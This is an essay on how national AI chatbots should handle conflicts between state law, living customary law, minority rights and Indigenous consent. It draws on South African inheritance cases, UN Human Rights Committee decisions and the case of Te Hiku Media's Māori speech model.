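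Until 2004, a daughter's right under state law to inherit from a father who left no will depended on his race. Under a 1927 statute, officials distributed the property of most Africans who left no will according to "Black law and custom". They took this to mean male primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits, or another man in the male line if there is no son, and women inherit nothing.

The Constitutional Court of South Africa ended this system in *Bhe and Others v Khayelitsha Magistrate and Others* (2004). Vuyo Mgolombane died in 2002, leaving his partner, Nontupheko Bhe, and two young daughters. They depended on him and lived in a temporary shelter on a plot he had bought with state housing subsidies. A magistrate made Mgolombane's father the sole heir. The father lived in another province and intended to sell the plot to pay for the funeral. The Court struck down the 1927 provisions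 as racist. It also struck down male primogeniture in the inheritance of property because it discriminated against women and against children born outside marriage.

The judges then needed a replacement. They distinguished official customary law, found in statutes, textbooks and past judgments, from living customary law, which Radebe (2025) defines as a community's actual practices, beliefs and norms as they develop. They called the official version "generally a poor reflection, if not a distortion" of true customary law, but they had too little evidence of the living version to apply it. They therefore extended the Intestate Succession Act, which already covered other South Africans, and adjusted it for men with several wives. They warned against treating this stopgap as permanent. In 2009 Parliament passed an act that largely adopted the same solution and took effect in 2010.

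Justice Ngcobo, who partly dissented, would have kept both customary law and the statute available. A family would first try to agree on which to apply, as families often do when they meet after a burial. If they could not agree, a magistrate would choose whichever was fair, considering who had contributed to the property and whether the deceased had left children or other dependents.

In *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2008), the same court considered whether a community could change its own custom. According to the Equal Rights Trust's *South African Constitutional Court Protects Customary Law's Development towards Gender Equality* (2008), the royal family of the Valoyi community in Limpopo province had decided in 1996 to end male primogeniture and pass the chieftainship to a former chief's daughter. After the sitting chief died in 2001, his eldest son disputed the decision. The Court sided with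 the daughter. Rautenbach (2019) contrasts this respect for a community's power to develop its own rules with the approach that fuses customary and common law to protect women and children. *Shilubana* concerned a chieftainship, so it doesn't decide who gets the plot, but it does mean that a chatbot can't establish a community's custom just by looking up its past practice.

We know more about living custom now than the judges did in 2004. *Reflection on Bhe v Magistrate Khayelitsha* (Himonga, 2017) compares the judgment with later fieldwork, in which people described family property as an "umbrella" for relatives in need across generations. One relative controls it on behalf of the others, and dividing it among a single generation would deprive the next. One participant, a judicial officer, said that families don't report such property to the state when its holder dies, so *Bhe* can't apply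 to it.

The fieldwork also found large differences between families. Some now let daughters or widows take charge of the property. Others deny women an inheritance, or make it depend on whether they had children with the deceased, and some male heirs have driven women out of family houses. The daughter's aunt and brother could therefore both be describing a living custom.

| Body of rules | Who gets the plot | Standing in court |
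|---|---|---|
| Statute | The three children, in equal shares | Binding when there is no will |
| Official customary law | The son | Struck down for property in 2004 |
| Living customary law | Varies; often the family keeps it, with a son or daughter in charge | The Constitution recognizes custom, but the statute governs this inheritance |

By Cover's standard, the Court had a weighty reason to strike down male primogeniture, since the rule denied women an equal right to property. A comparable reason for dividing up family property is harder to find, and Himonga objects that the majority ignored the concept of family property when it chose its remedy. Soon after the judgment, van Niekerk predicted that abolishing a core rule of customary law would be a theoretical exercise and would widen the gap between official and living law. The families who don't report their property support this prediction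 and show how hard it is for a court to end a law that people still want.

### Three possible replies

The chatbot could give the daughter only the state's rule, that she, her sister and her brother each inherit a third. That answer is correct and protects her against her brother's claim. But it doesn't explain why her aunt disagrees or tell her that the heirs could make a different arrangement. The Constitutional Court allowed everyone with an interest in the estate to agree on one, and told officials to make sure that stronger relatives hadn't exploited weaker ones.

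The state's rule can also produce a result that nobody in the family wanted. If each of the three heirs dies without a will or a spouse and leaves three children, nine people will own the plot, and 27 will own it after another such generation. An opinion piece in the Daily Maverick (2025) describes houses with five, 10 or 20 legal owners, and attributes this to the statute and to a rule against registering a property as a family house.

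The problem began before *Bhe*. *Recognising the family house* (Bolt and Masha, 2019) traces it to the last years of apartheid, when the state turned family houses in Black townships into private property. Permits for these houses had listed several family members, but the state registered individual owners. Now that those owners are dying, their relatives are fighting over who owns the houses.

Even state law is not always consistent. The Conversation's *Who owns the traditional 'family home' in South Africa?* (2024) discusses a Johannesburg High Court ruling on control of a family house and observes that South African law makes no provision for the idea of a family house. *Johannesburg High Court Recognises Property as Family Home*, a press statement from Lawyers for Human Rights, describes an order of that court that gave all members of the Dhlamini family the right to stay in a house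 that someone else owned on paper. These disagreements within the state support Shahar's objection to Griffiths, in *State, Society and the Relations Between Them*, that the weak–strong distinction treats the state as unified and clearly separate from society.

Giving only the customary rule would do more damage. If the chatbot relied on the official version, it would tell the daughter that her brother inherits, and she might leave a house she owns a third of. If it relied on her aunt's version, she wouldn't learn about her share, which she would need to know if her brother tried to evict her.

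The most useful reply would explain both and tell her which one a court would enforce. The chatbot could say that without a will the three children inherit equally, so her brother can't claim the whole plot as the only son. It could add that many families regard such a house as everyone's, and that the siblings can agree to keep it jointly but should put the agreement in writing, because they can't register the plot as a family house. It should also ask what her family did when her grandparents died, and tell her where to get help if relatives press her to sign something. This reply puts state law first only in predicting what a court would do, so she can still decide that she owes her family more than the law requires.

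### How writing changes custom

To give that reply, a model needs some information about living custom, but it is trained mainly on texts. The legal scholar Thandabantu Nhlapo, whom the Court quoted in *Bhe*, gives an example of how written law can distort custom. Before colonial rule, everyone under the head of a household counted as a minor, including unmarried sons and married sons who had not yet set up their own homes. Colonial law then made it a formal rule that women were minors for life. Women lost both their informal ways of turning the rules to their advantage and the protection of the formal legal system.

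Writing down a rule can also preserve it after the conditions that made it reasonable have gone. In the traditional extended family, the eldest son took control of the property and had to support everyone who had depended on his father. He also had to consult the widow, who could stop him from wasting the family's assets. In *Bhe* the Constitutional Court found that heirs in modern cities often took the property without the responsibilities. Many families had adapted their practice, but magistrates kept applying the written rule.

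A language model is likely to repeat the magistrates' mistake. Codes, textbooks and decades of judgments state the official rule in clear, general terms, and even the judges who struck it down had to set it out first. Families mostly settle their own practices in conversation, and these vary between families. A model trained on this material will probably produce "under customary law, the eldest son inherits" more readily than a description of what a particular family would do. This prediction is based on how models learn and not on measured results. If it is right, the old rule could regain some influence when a brother reads the chatbot's answer aloud at the family meeting.

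Better sources would help. In *Mgenge v Mokoena*, a case Radebe describes, the court looked beyond a marriage certificate and investigated the living customary law for itself. A chatbot can't summon witnesses, but it can ask the user questions and draw on recent fieldwork. Fieldwork goes out of date too, and Himonga warns that any precedent has limited value for understanding a system that keeps evolving. A chatbot that describes a custom should therefore say where and when somebody observed it.

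### Gang codes, convenient rules and equal treatment

Brian Tamanaha, a legal theorist, has argued since the 1990s that legal pluralists can't say where law stops, because if every rule a group enforces is law, table manners are law too. Griffiths eventually conceded the point and proposed the term "normative pluralism" instead. Sally Engle Merry's *Legal pluralism* (1988), a review of the field, found scholars applying the idea to factories, corporations and universities. *Jurispathic Baltimore?* (2016) uses Cover's theory to analyze *The Wire*, a television drama about the drug trade, and finds rival normative universes that work much like law. Simon Roberts's *Against Legal Pluralism* is also critical, but grants that scholars gained a great deal by looking beyond the state.

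*Legal Pluralism and Analytical Jurisprudence* makes a related criticism, that pluralists confuse the question of what law is with factual, legal and political questions. A chatbot can keep these questions separate. The daughter needs to know that her relatives follow a rule about the house and what may happen if she ignores it, whatever we call the rule. The label matters more when somebody has to decide which groups get an override. A gang's code shouldn't qualify, even if its members obey it faithfully. South Africa's Constitution already recognizes customary law, so Tamanaha's objection has little force in the daughter's case, though it is more serious in countries that recognize only state law.

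People may also pick whichever rule suits them. The brother could ask the chatbot about custom while his sister asks about the statute, and each could bring a different answer to the family meeting. In 1981 the anthropologist Keebet von Benda-Beckmann described similar "forum shopping" in a village in West Sumatra, where people in a dispute chose the institution they hoped would favor them. A chatbot makes this easier, but its developer can limit the problem by tying the choice of law to the estate rather than to the person asking, so that both siblings get the same account. Ngcobo's proposal does this, because either the whole family agrees on the law or a magistrate chooses it. The brother can give up his own third of the plot out of respect for custom, but he can't use an override to take his sister's.

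South Africa's history also supports the worry about equality before the law. The 1927 statute assigned people a legal system by skin color, whatever their circumstances or wishes. A chatbot that assumed a person with a Zulu name lived by customary law would be doing something similar, so it should ask the person instead. However, a single rule for everyone can also treat people unequally. Critics of the majority's remedy in *Bhe* pointed out that the Intestate Succession Act assumes a nuclear family, so it fits parents and children better than an extended family that shares a house. A country could let families keep such houses jointly, with a rights floor that stops them from excluding daughters.

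### Which law a law-following system would follow

Some recent proposals would require AI systems to obey the law, much as people must. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, should refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to. This rule gives clear guidance on fraud and violence, which almost every legal order forbids, but less clear guidance on the plot. If the brother told an agent to sell the whole plot, it should refuse, because he owns only a third. If all three heirs wanted to sell, the statute would allow it, but their aunt could object that the house also belongs to grandchildren who aren't born yet.

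An agent that followed only state law would make the sale. But South Africa's Constitution requires courts to apply customary law where it applies, so an agent following state law still has to consider custom. State laws can also conflict with each other. *Considering the ownership of house property in customary law* identifies a potential conflict between two South African statutes over who owns property in polygamous customary marriages.

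*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a written constitution for training a sovereign model, using Denmark as its example. The constitution's drafters would mark each provision as settled, contested or "underdetermined", meaning deliberately left open. The paper's main example of underdetermined provisions is conflicts between legal orders. The constitution would require the model to act lawfully within whichever order applied, and leave the rest until its developers knew where people would use it. This could work for a Danish model used in Germany, but it doesn't help with the plot, because the statute and the family's custom apply to the same people in the same house.

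The "contested" category fits the plot better. For a contested provision, the constitution would contain a main version and one or more minority versions with equal standing. Whoever asked for this status would have to show that the disagreement persisted after informed discussion, was shared by a group and not just held by individuals, and concerned values rather than facts. Family property could probably meet all three conditions. But requiring proof is risky for customs that people rarely write down, since a lack of evidence kept living customary law out of the remedy in *Bhe*.

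Beltoft and colleagues also want the same body to draft the main and minority versions, because they expect a separate body to write the minority's version less well. This arrangement could repeat what happened in South Africa, where the state wrote its own version of African custom into law and courts were still applying it to African families in the 2000s. The proposed process does include representatives of everyone affected, which could prevent this if people who live in family houses help write the provision on family property.

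## What minority rights law requires of a national default

South Africa's Constitutional Court could strike down male primogeniture because the country's constitution guarantees equality. Treaties also limit how states may treat minorities, whatever their constitutions provide. The broadest is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty that more than 170 states have joined. International bodies have applied minority rights to schools, reserves and reindeer pastures, and we can use the same tests to judge a chatbot that a state provides.

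### A prohibition that creates duties

Under Article 27 of the Covenant, people who belong to ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities "shall not be denied the right" to enjoy their culture, practice their religion or use their language with other members of their group. On a narrow reading, the state only has to leave them alone, so a ministry could offer a chatbot only in the official language as long as nobody stopped people from speaking another one.

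The Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors the Covenant, reads the article more broadly. In *General comment No. 23* (1994), the Committee argues that Article 27 recognizes a right that nobody may deny, so the state has to protect it against private persons as well as officials. Individuals hold the right, but they can enjoy it only if their group can maintain its culture, language or religion, so the state may also have to support the group. The Committee calls these steps "positive measures".

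The Committee also separates Article 27 from the ban on discrimination. It rejects some governments' claim that they have no minorities because they treat everyone alike. Whether a minority exists depends on objective criteria, not on the government's decision. The article also protects non-citizens, including migrant workers and visitors. However, nobody may exercise these rights in a way that conflicts with the rest of the Covenant. This limit resembles a rights floor, because a minority can't use its culture to justify taking away its own members' rights.

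### Equality in fact

The idea that equality can require different treatment is older than the Covenant. After joining the League of Nations, Albania declared in 1921 that its minorities would enjoy the same treatment as other Albanians "in law and in fact", and an equal right to run schools at their own expense. In 1933 Albania changed its constitution to reserve education to the state and close every private school, including those of its Greek communities. The government argued that it hadn't discriminated, because the closures applied to the majority too, and that exempting minority schools would create a privilege.

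The League asked the Permanent Court of International Justice for its opinion, and in *Minority Schools in Albania* (1935) the Court rejected the government's argument. The Court reasoned that equality in law rules out discrimination, but equality in fact may require different treatment to reach "an equilibrium between different situations". After the closures, majority children would still have state schools that suited them, while minority children would lose the schools that suited them. Protecting minority schools therefore prevented a privilege for the majority. The Court also set aside the government's evidence that it was improving state schools for minorities, because the 1921 declaration treated such schooling as an addition to private schools, not a replacement.

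Three of the eleven judges dissented. Hurst (1935) argued that an "equal right" means equality between the minority and other nationals, which implies that a state can deny a right to everyone without breaching equality. The opinion was only advisory, and it interpreted Albania's declaration, which, unlike Article 27, expressly mentioned schools. But the Human Rights Committee similarly accepts that a state may treat a minority differently to correct conditions that impair the minority's rights, provided it uses reasonable and objective criteria.

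### Belonging to a minority

Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman, lived with her parents on the Tobique Reserve in Canada until 1970, when she married a man who was not an Indian under Canadian law. By marrying him, she lost her legal status as an Indian and with it the right to live on the reserve. An Indian man who married a non-Indian woman would have kept his status. When her marriage broke up, Lovelace wanted to return to the reserve permanently. Canada argued that it needed a legal definition of "Indian" to protect reserve land, and that nineteenth-century farming communities had seen non-Indian men as a greater threat to that land than non-Indian women.

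In *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), the Human Rights Committee held that Lovelace's legal status did not settle whether she belonged to the minority. People who grew up on a reserve, have kept their ties to the community and want to maintain them must normally count as members. The Committee accepted that a state can restrict who lives on a reserve and that "not every interference" is a denial of rights, but it required any restriction to have a reasonable and objective justification and be consistent with the rest of the Covenant. Canada had violated Article 27 because Lovelace couldn't find a Maliseet community outside the reserve, and excluding her was not necessary to preserve the tribe's identity.

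The decision matters for any chatbot that offers special settings to a minority. If a state opened a Maliseet version only to people on its official register, it would shut out someone in Lovelace's position. (Cases in which the community itself rejects a person raise further problems, which belong with internal minorities.)

### From a quarry to dried-out pastures

The Committee has had more trouble deciding how much interference amounts to a denial. In *Länsman et al. v. Finland* (1994), 48 Sámi reindeer breeders objected to a stone quarry on a mountain in their herding area. The permit allowed a company to take 5,000 cubic metres of stone, but it had taken only about 30 so far. The Committee agreed that reindeer herding was part of Sámi culture, even when herders used modern technology. It refused to give Finland a "margin of appreciation", meaning extra discretion to judge its own case.

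The breeders still lost, because the Committee distinguished measures that deny people their culture from measures with "a certain limited impact" on their way of life. Finland had consulted the breeders, the permit conditions largely kept the quarrying out of the grazing season, and herding didn't appear to have suffered. But the Committee warned that mining on a much larger scale might violate Article 27.

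Herders from the same area later complained about logging. In 2005, the Human Rights Committee again found no violation, because the parties disagreed about what had harmed the herding and the number of reindeer was still fairly high. But it recognized that a series of measures can together violate Article 27, even if they happen at different times and in different places.

The outcome was different for Ángela Poma Poma, an Aymara farmer who raised alpacas and llamas at 4,000 metres in the Peruvian Andes. The government had diverted a river and drilled wells to supply the coastal city of Tacna. She said that this had degraded 10,000 hectares of Aymara pasture and killed thousands of animals, and Peru did not contest the damage in any detail. In *Poma Poma v. Peru* (Communication No. 1457/2006, 2009), the Human Rights Committee accepted that a state may promote economic development, but found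 against Peru because it had consulted neither her nor her community, required no independent study of the effects on herding, and done nothing to limit or repair the harm.

ESCR-Net, a network of human rights organizations, notes that in the quarry case the Committee stressed consultation without saying whether the minority had to agree. In *Poma Poma* the Committee said that a measure that substantially interferes with a community's culturally significant economic activities is acceptable only if the members can take part effectively in the decision, they continue to benefit from their traditional economy, and the measure is proportionate. Effective participation requires "not mere consultation but the free, prior and informed consent" of the community's members. The UN's 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples also uses the phrase "free, prior and informed consent."

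### The two European treaties

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, has two treaties that go into more detail. One, the Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities, commits states to promote "full and effective equality" for members of these minorities. It also lets each person choose whether to be treated as a member, so a chatbot that assigned users to a minority by surname would fit poorly with this provision. In one opinion, the Convention's Advisory Committee expressed alarm at budget cuts in Finland that could reduce minorities' access to health care and other services, and stressed that authorities at every level are responsible for assessing how their actions affect equality.

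The European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages protects languages but gives individual speakers no rights they can enforce in court. According to a Council of Europe report on Finland, states follow a general policy for all the languages the Charter covers, then choose more specific commitments for particular languages. The protection speakers get therefore depends partly on which commitments their government has chosen.

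The Council of Europe's *Study on certain aspects of regional or minority language protection* (2026) lists 38 states that have ratified the Framework Convention and 25 that have ratified the Charter. Estonia has ratified only the Convention, so the Charter doesn't apply to its school tutor. The study warns that AI tools depend on digital infrastructure such as automatic translation and speech recognition, so languages with little or none of it risk further marginalization.

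The *Statement of the Committee of Experts* (2022), from the Charter's experts, encourages states to include minority languages in AI research and to plan AI applications together with the speakers and private companies. It gives no guidance on the values or opinions these applications should express. *No language left behind* (Birnie, 2025) finds that existing international and European instruments leave a significant gap because they don't explicitly include minority languages in AI.

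### A tutor for 100,000 pupils

The decisions and treaties suggest three questions about a nationally aligned public chatbot:

1. Does it deny a group the use of its language or the practice of its religion?
2. Did the state consult the group and, if the effects are severe, obtain its members' consent?
3. Does equal treatment require different treatment for this group?

The treaty bodies do not appear to have put these questions to any chatbot, so the answers below are an extrapolation.

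Suppose the education ministry of the imagined country gives an AI tutor to all 100,000 secondary school pupils. The tutor works only in the official language, and the ministry blocks every other chatbot on school devices. Six thousand of the pupils speak a minority language at home, and most of their families belong to a small church that rests on Saturdays. Teachers from this community have built a modest tutor of their own, but the block makes it useless in class.

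The ministry's choice of language probably doesn't deny the minority the right to use its own language. Article 27 protects people's right to use their language among themselves, in private or in public, but it doesn't clearly entitle them to public services in that language. Blocking the teachers' tutor is more serious, because it resembles the closure of Albania's private schools. The ban applies to everyone, but majority pupils still have a tutor in their home language. If the reasoning in the Albanian case carried over to Article 27, a promise by the ministry to improve its own tutor wouldn't fully answer the complaint.

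The effect on religion depends on details that a ministry could easily overlook. If the tutor schedules a practice test every Saturday and pupils can move it to Sunday, the impact is limited. If they can't move it and the result counts toward their grades, they have to choose between their marks and their day of rest. The ministry would then need a reasonable and objective justification, and the convenience of a single timetable seems a poor one. Following the 2005 logging decision, we should also consider the tutor's effects together with those of other public systems. If a tutor, a library assistant and an exam registration chatbot all ignore the minority's language, their combined harm could be greater than we would expect from looking at any one of them.

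A notice on the ministry's website, in the official language, would hardly count as effective participation. The Finnish herders at least influenced which months quarrying could take place. The ministry could similarly have the community's teachers test the tutor before its release, while there is still time to change the timetable. Whether the ministry would need the community's consent is less clear. *Poma Poma* concerned the collapse of a community's livelihood, and the Committee stated its consent rule for economic activities. A tutor that gradually replaced the minority's language in its own schools might do comparable damage to the culture, but nobody has established that the rule covers such a case.

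Equality in fact is likely to cost money. Suppose the ministry has a budget of 10 million euros for the tutor and spends it equally, at 100 euros per pupil. The minority's 6,000 pupils would account for 600,000 euros, but a good version in their language might cost 2 million, because much of the work is the same for 6,000 pupils as for 60,000. Paying for it would raise spending on each minority pupil to about 333 euros and reduce spending on every other pupil to about 85. A ministry might therefore prefer identical treatment, but identical spending can leave the minority without a usable tutor. The Committee's criteria would allow the unequal budget, but they don't specify how large a difference a state must accept.

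Minority rights law gives minorities less help with contested opinions. Suppose the small church marries same-sex couples, while the tutor presents the belief that marriage is between a man and a woman as the country's normal view. The church's members can still teach their beliefs and hold their weddings, so the tutor's default alone probably doesn't deny them their religion. Their complaint would be stronger if the tutor couldn't describe the church's teaching accurately, or if it marked a pupil's accurate description as wrong.

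### The dissenter without a group

Article 27 doesn't help the brother who wants to marry his boyfriend. It covers ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities. He doesn't belong to this church, and being gay doesn't make him a member of any such minority. Nor does the article help a pupil from the majority who has rejected her family's religion and knows nobody else who has. For either of them, the ministry has no community to consult and no shared language or worship to support.

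They have to rely on the rights that belong to everyone. Article 18 of the Covenant protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, including the freedom to change one's religion or have none, and forbids coercion in matters of belief. Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions without interference and to seek, receive and share information. A state may never restrict the holding of an opinion, and it may restrict the expression of one only by law and where necessary for a listed purpose, such as protecting other people's rights or public morals.

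These articles would bar the ministry from making the pupil profess a belief for a good mark or punishing her for what she tells the tutor. They might also help the brother if the state blocked other sources and its own chatbot refused to discuss same-sex marriage. But they don't clearly require a public chatbot to present his view unprompted, and he can't use them to demand a different default.

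The Committee's record on this subject has changed. In *Hertzberg v. Finland* (1982), it allowed Finland's state-controlled broadcaster to censor programs about homosexuality, reasoning that public morals differ between countries and that broadcasts could reach children. Thirty years later, in *Fedotova v. Russia* (2012), it found that Russia had violated a woman's freedom of expression by fining her for displaying posters near a school, one of which declared that homosexuality is normal. The brother could cite *Fedotova* against a law that punished him for speaking. It would help him less against a government that lets him speak but won't let its chatbot repeat what he says, because neither decision required a state to broadcast anyone's opinion.

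### Where the protection runs out

Article 27 gives rights to persons, not groups. A church can't use it to claim authority over a chatbot's answers for all its members, although several members can complain together, as the reindeer breeders did. The Covenant also recognizes the right of peoples to self-determination, but the Committee won't decide individual complaints about that right and declined to do so for Poma Poma. Article 27 could therefore support an override that individual members want, but it is a weaker basis for one that a community's leaders would impose on all of them.

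Governments can also try to avoid these duties by denying that they have minorities. Three of the 26 states that answered the Council of Europe's survey reported having no regional or minority languages. Szalai points out that non-recognition in national law doesn't stop the Human Rights Committee from hearing a complaint, but a formal declaration can. When France joined the Covenant, it declared that Article 27 didn't apply to it, so the Committee has declined to hear Breton speakers' complaints under the article. The Framework Convention leaves "national minority" undefined, and some states, including Estonia and Germany, have limited the term to their own citizens.

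Several of the governments most interested in national alignment are outside the Committee's jurisdiction. The United Arab Emirates hasn't joined the Covenant, and China has signed but never ratified it. Individuals can complain only against member states that have also accepted a separate protocol, which the United States and the United Kingdom have not.

People who can complain are unlikely to gain much. An older article by the Carnegie Council reported that the Committee had rejected nearly every such complaint or declared it inadmissible. Even a successful complaint may change little, because the Committee can't enforce its decisions. Eight years after *Poma Poma*, the Andean legal organization CAPAJ (2017) complained to the UN that Peru had not implemented the decision. Canada changed its law in 1985, after Lovelace's victory, but Robinson, in *Boomerang or Backfire*, questions how much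 credit the Committee deserves. The European Court of Human Rights issues binding judgments, but the convention it applies has no article on minority rights. The court's *Guide on the case-law of the Convention* collects minority cases brought under many other provisions.

The procedure is also too slow for software. Lovelace waited more than three and a half years for a decision, and Poma Poma more than four. Complainants normally have to go through their national courts first. By the time the Committee ruled on the imaginary tutor, the ministry would probably have replaced its model several times, and the pupil who complained would have left school.

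Private developers such as OpenAI and Mistral are not parties to any of these treaties and have no obligations under Article 27, although the states that buy their models do. The Finnish quarry belonged to a private company, but the Committee still examined Finland's conduct because public authorities had issued the permit and signed the contract. A ministry that orders an AI tutor from a company is in a similar position. The state's responsibility is harder to establish when people choose a foreign chatbot themselves, though its duty to protect minorities from private acts could still require some regulation. For a public tutor, the ministry would need contract terms on languages, testing by minority speakers and access to other tools. It would also need a way to check that the company had met those terms, which is difficult if the buyer can't inspect the underlying model, as Meinhardt and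 colleagues found of OpenAI's national partnerships.

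## Indigenous peoples, self-determination and consent

Sandra Lovelace, Ángela Poma Poma and the Finnish reindeer herders all belonged to Indigenous peoples, but they brought their complaints as members of minorities. Minority rights law presupposes the state's authority and limits how the state may use it. Many Indigenous peoples dispute that authority itself, because they governed themselves before the state existed and never agreed to give up self-government.

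### Authority older than the state

Albert Barume, the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples, wrote that Indigenous land rights are "inherent and do not originate from State authority or recognition", as Te Ao Māori News (2026) reported. Barume traces these rights to the long ownership and use of land by distinct nations before colonization or state borders. Many Indigenous peoples reason the same way about their laws, languages and knowledge.

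If a parliament lets a church set its school chatbot's answers, a later parliament can withdraw that override. But if a people's authority is inherent, the state only acknowledges a power the people already had, much as one government recognizes another. Taking the override away would then wrong the people, even if parliament followed its own procedures.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised an objection to such claims in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992). Two centuries ago a people's claim to land may have been just, but it may no longer be just if many other people have come to depend on that land. The objection is weaker for languages and stories, because nobody else depends on a people's funeral songs for a living. It would be stronger against a people that wanted to control everything a national chatbot said about a river shared with other communities.

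### The 2007 Declaration

The UN General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* in 2007. Article 27 of the Covenant gives rights to persons, but the Declaration gives many of its rights to peoples. The Declaration doesn't mention AI, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Article | What it provides | What it could mean for a national model |
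|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | Self-determination, and self-government in "internal and local affairs" | The people choose the AI tools and defaults for their own schools and offices |
| 13 | The right to pass on languages, histories and oral traditions, and to keep their own names for places and persons | The model knows and gives the people's own names |
| 18 | Participation in decisions through representatives they choose themselves | The ministry can't pick a convenient spokesperson |
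| 19 | States must consult them, in order to obtain their consent, before adopting measures that may affect them | The ministry asks before it adopts the model |
| 31 | Control of cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and the intellectual property in them | Developers need permission to train on the people's stories |

Article 13, on names, could conflict directly with a state's official position. In 2025 President Trump restored the name Mount McKinley to the highest mountain in North America, which the Koyukon people of Alaska call Denali. A chatbot aligned to the official position might use only "Mount McKinley", but Article 13 is a reason to give both names.

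Under the Declaration, Indigenous peoples may also run their own schools and media in their own languages, and state education and state-owned media must reflect their cultures. A people could therefore build its own AI tutor and still object to how the national tutor portrays it to other children.

Article 4 limits the right to self-government to internal and local affairs, so a people couldn't use it to change what the national chatbot tells everyone about income tax. Article 46 rules out any reading that would justify breaking up a state. It also requires respect for everyone's human rights, which works much like a rights floor.

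The Declaration is a resolution, not a treaty, so it doesn't bind states by itself. More than 140 states voted for it. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, though all four endorsed it later. Canada did so without qualification in 2016, according to the Department of Justice Canada. In 2021 Canada passed an act committing the federal government to bring its laws into line with the Declaration. Some of the Declaration's text repeats binding law, such as Article 3, which takes its wording almost entirely from the Covenant. A separate 1989 treaty, the International Labour Organization's Convention 169, requires states to consult Indigenous peoples with the aim of reaching agreement or consent, but only about two dozen states have joined it.

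### What consent would require

Free, prior and informed consent means that a people agrees without pressure, before the decision, and with a proper understanding of what it is agreeing to. Whether this amounts to a veto is disputed. Global Issues' *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) describes it as a right to approve or reject any activity that affects a people's land, resources or heritage. Articles 10 and 29 of the Declaration forbid states from relocating a people, or storing hazardous materials on its land, without consent. But Article 19 only obliges states to consult "in order to obtain" consent, and leaves open what happens if the people refuse.

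Suppose the ministry with the AI tutor finds 500 hours of recordings in a national archive, in which elders of an Indigenous people tell stories and recite genealogies. It wants to train the tutor on them and use it in the people's schools. If the people objected to the tutor after a real effort to reach agreement, the ministry could argue that Article 19 let it go ahead, though Article 14 gives the people control of any schools they run themselves. The ministry would have a much weaker argument for using the recordings, because Article 31 gives the people control over their oral traditions, and that control would mean little if they couldn't refuse.

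For the consent to be valid, the ministry would have to ask before its engineers copied the files, and it couldn't make school funding depend on the answer. It would have to explain that the model might generate stories no elder ever told, and that a foreign company might run it. The people could agree to only part of the request, for example by releasing everyday conversation but withholding the genealogies.

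The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) would add further requirements. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network that promotes Indigenous control of data, published them in 2019 as guidelines with no legal force of their own (*IKTRACE*, 2026). Collective benefit would require the people to gain something from the model, such as a tutor that works in their language. Authority to control would let them decide about later uses, so the ministry couldn't pass the recordings on to the tax office's chatbot without their consent. Responsibility would oblige the ministry to report how it used the data and to help the people develop their own skills. Ethics would put the people's rights and well-being first at every stage, including after release.

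First Nations in Canada have a similar set of principles called OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), which *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) presents alongside CARE. Under either set, the ministry couldn't defend itself by pointing out that anyone can download the recordings. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that a fully open data collection can still violate a community's collective authority.

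Withdrawing consent is harder with a trained model than with a book, because the model doesn't store each recording separately where it can be found and deleted. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained its speech recognition model, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a request on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user mmitchell proposed retraining and re-releasing Whisper without the Māori data. That would mean repeating the whole training run to remove 0.2 percent of the audio. A ministry that planned ahead could keep what the model learns from the recordings in a separate add-on file, and delete the file if the people withdrew consent.

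### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media is a Māori radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand. Five iwi, or tribes, have owned it collectively since 1990. For decades it recorded elders who had grown up speaking Māori. The government had long suppressed the language, and about 71,000 people now speak it at a high level. According to the station's own account, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), elders and other native speakers met in May 2013 and confirmed that the station's purpose was to pass on the language of their region. The archive eventually grew too large for the staff to transcribe by hand, so they decided to teach a computer to do it.

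They first explained the project to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud, then opened it to everyone. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that in ten days more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, which produced more than 300 hours of speech. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues (2024), who work at the station, reports that the first model learned from a total of nearly 400 hours of labeled audio. Whisper's training data contained more than three times as much Māori.

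To evaluate the model, the team first looked at FLEURS, a public multilingual test. Its Māori sentences are translations from Wikipedia, read aloud by four people, two of them with poor pronunciation. The sentences mention Māori people only four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. The team therefore built its own test from the speech of 37 people, including native speakers born before 1930.

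On this test, the model's word error rate fell from 27 to 10 percent. The rate counts the words the model gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words spoken, so a 1,000-word interview would contain about 100 errors instead of 270. NVIDIA, whose software the station uses, reports 92 percent accuracy for Māori and 82 percent for speech that mixes Māori and English. These figures may come from different recordings, so they don't show a further improvement. The current model has 120 million parameters (its adjustable numbers), about a thirteenth as many as the large version of Whisper.

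The test also reflects a choice about values. The community most wanted to restore the sound of the oldest speakers. The team accepted that as the model got better at those speakers' speech, it got slightly worse at mixed speech and at the speech of younger people who had learned Māori as children. The model's results on FLEURS also got worse, so a developer who judged models by FLEURS might have rejected the changes the community wanted.

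Te Hiku has kept control of the recordings and turned down companies that offered to buy them, according to *IKTRACE*. Under its license, which is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, the station holds the data as a guardian rather than an owner, and any benefit must go back to the people the data came from. Te Hiku also decided not to release the data openly because, according to the license, most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology, so openness would mainly help outsiders.

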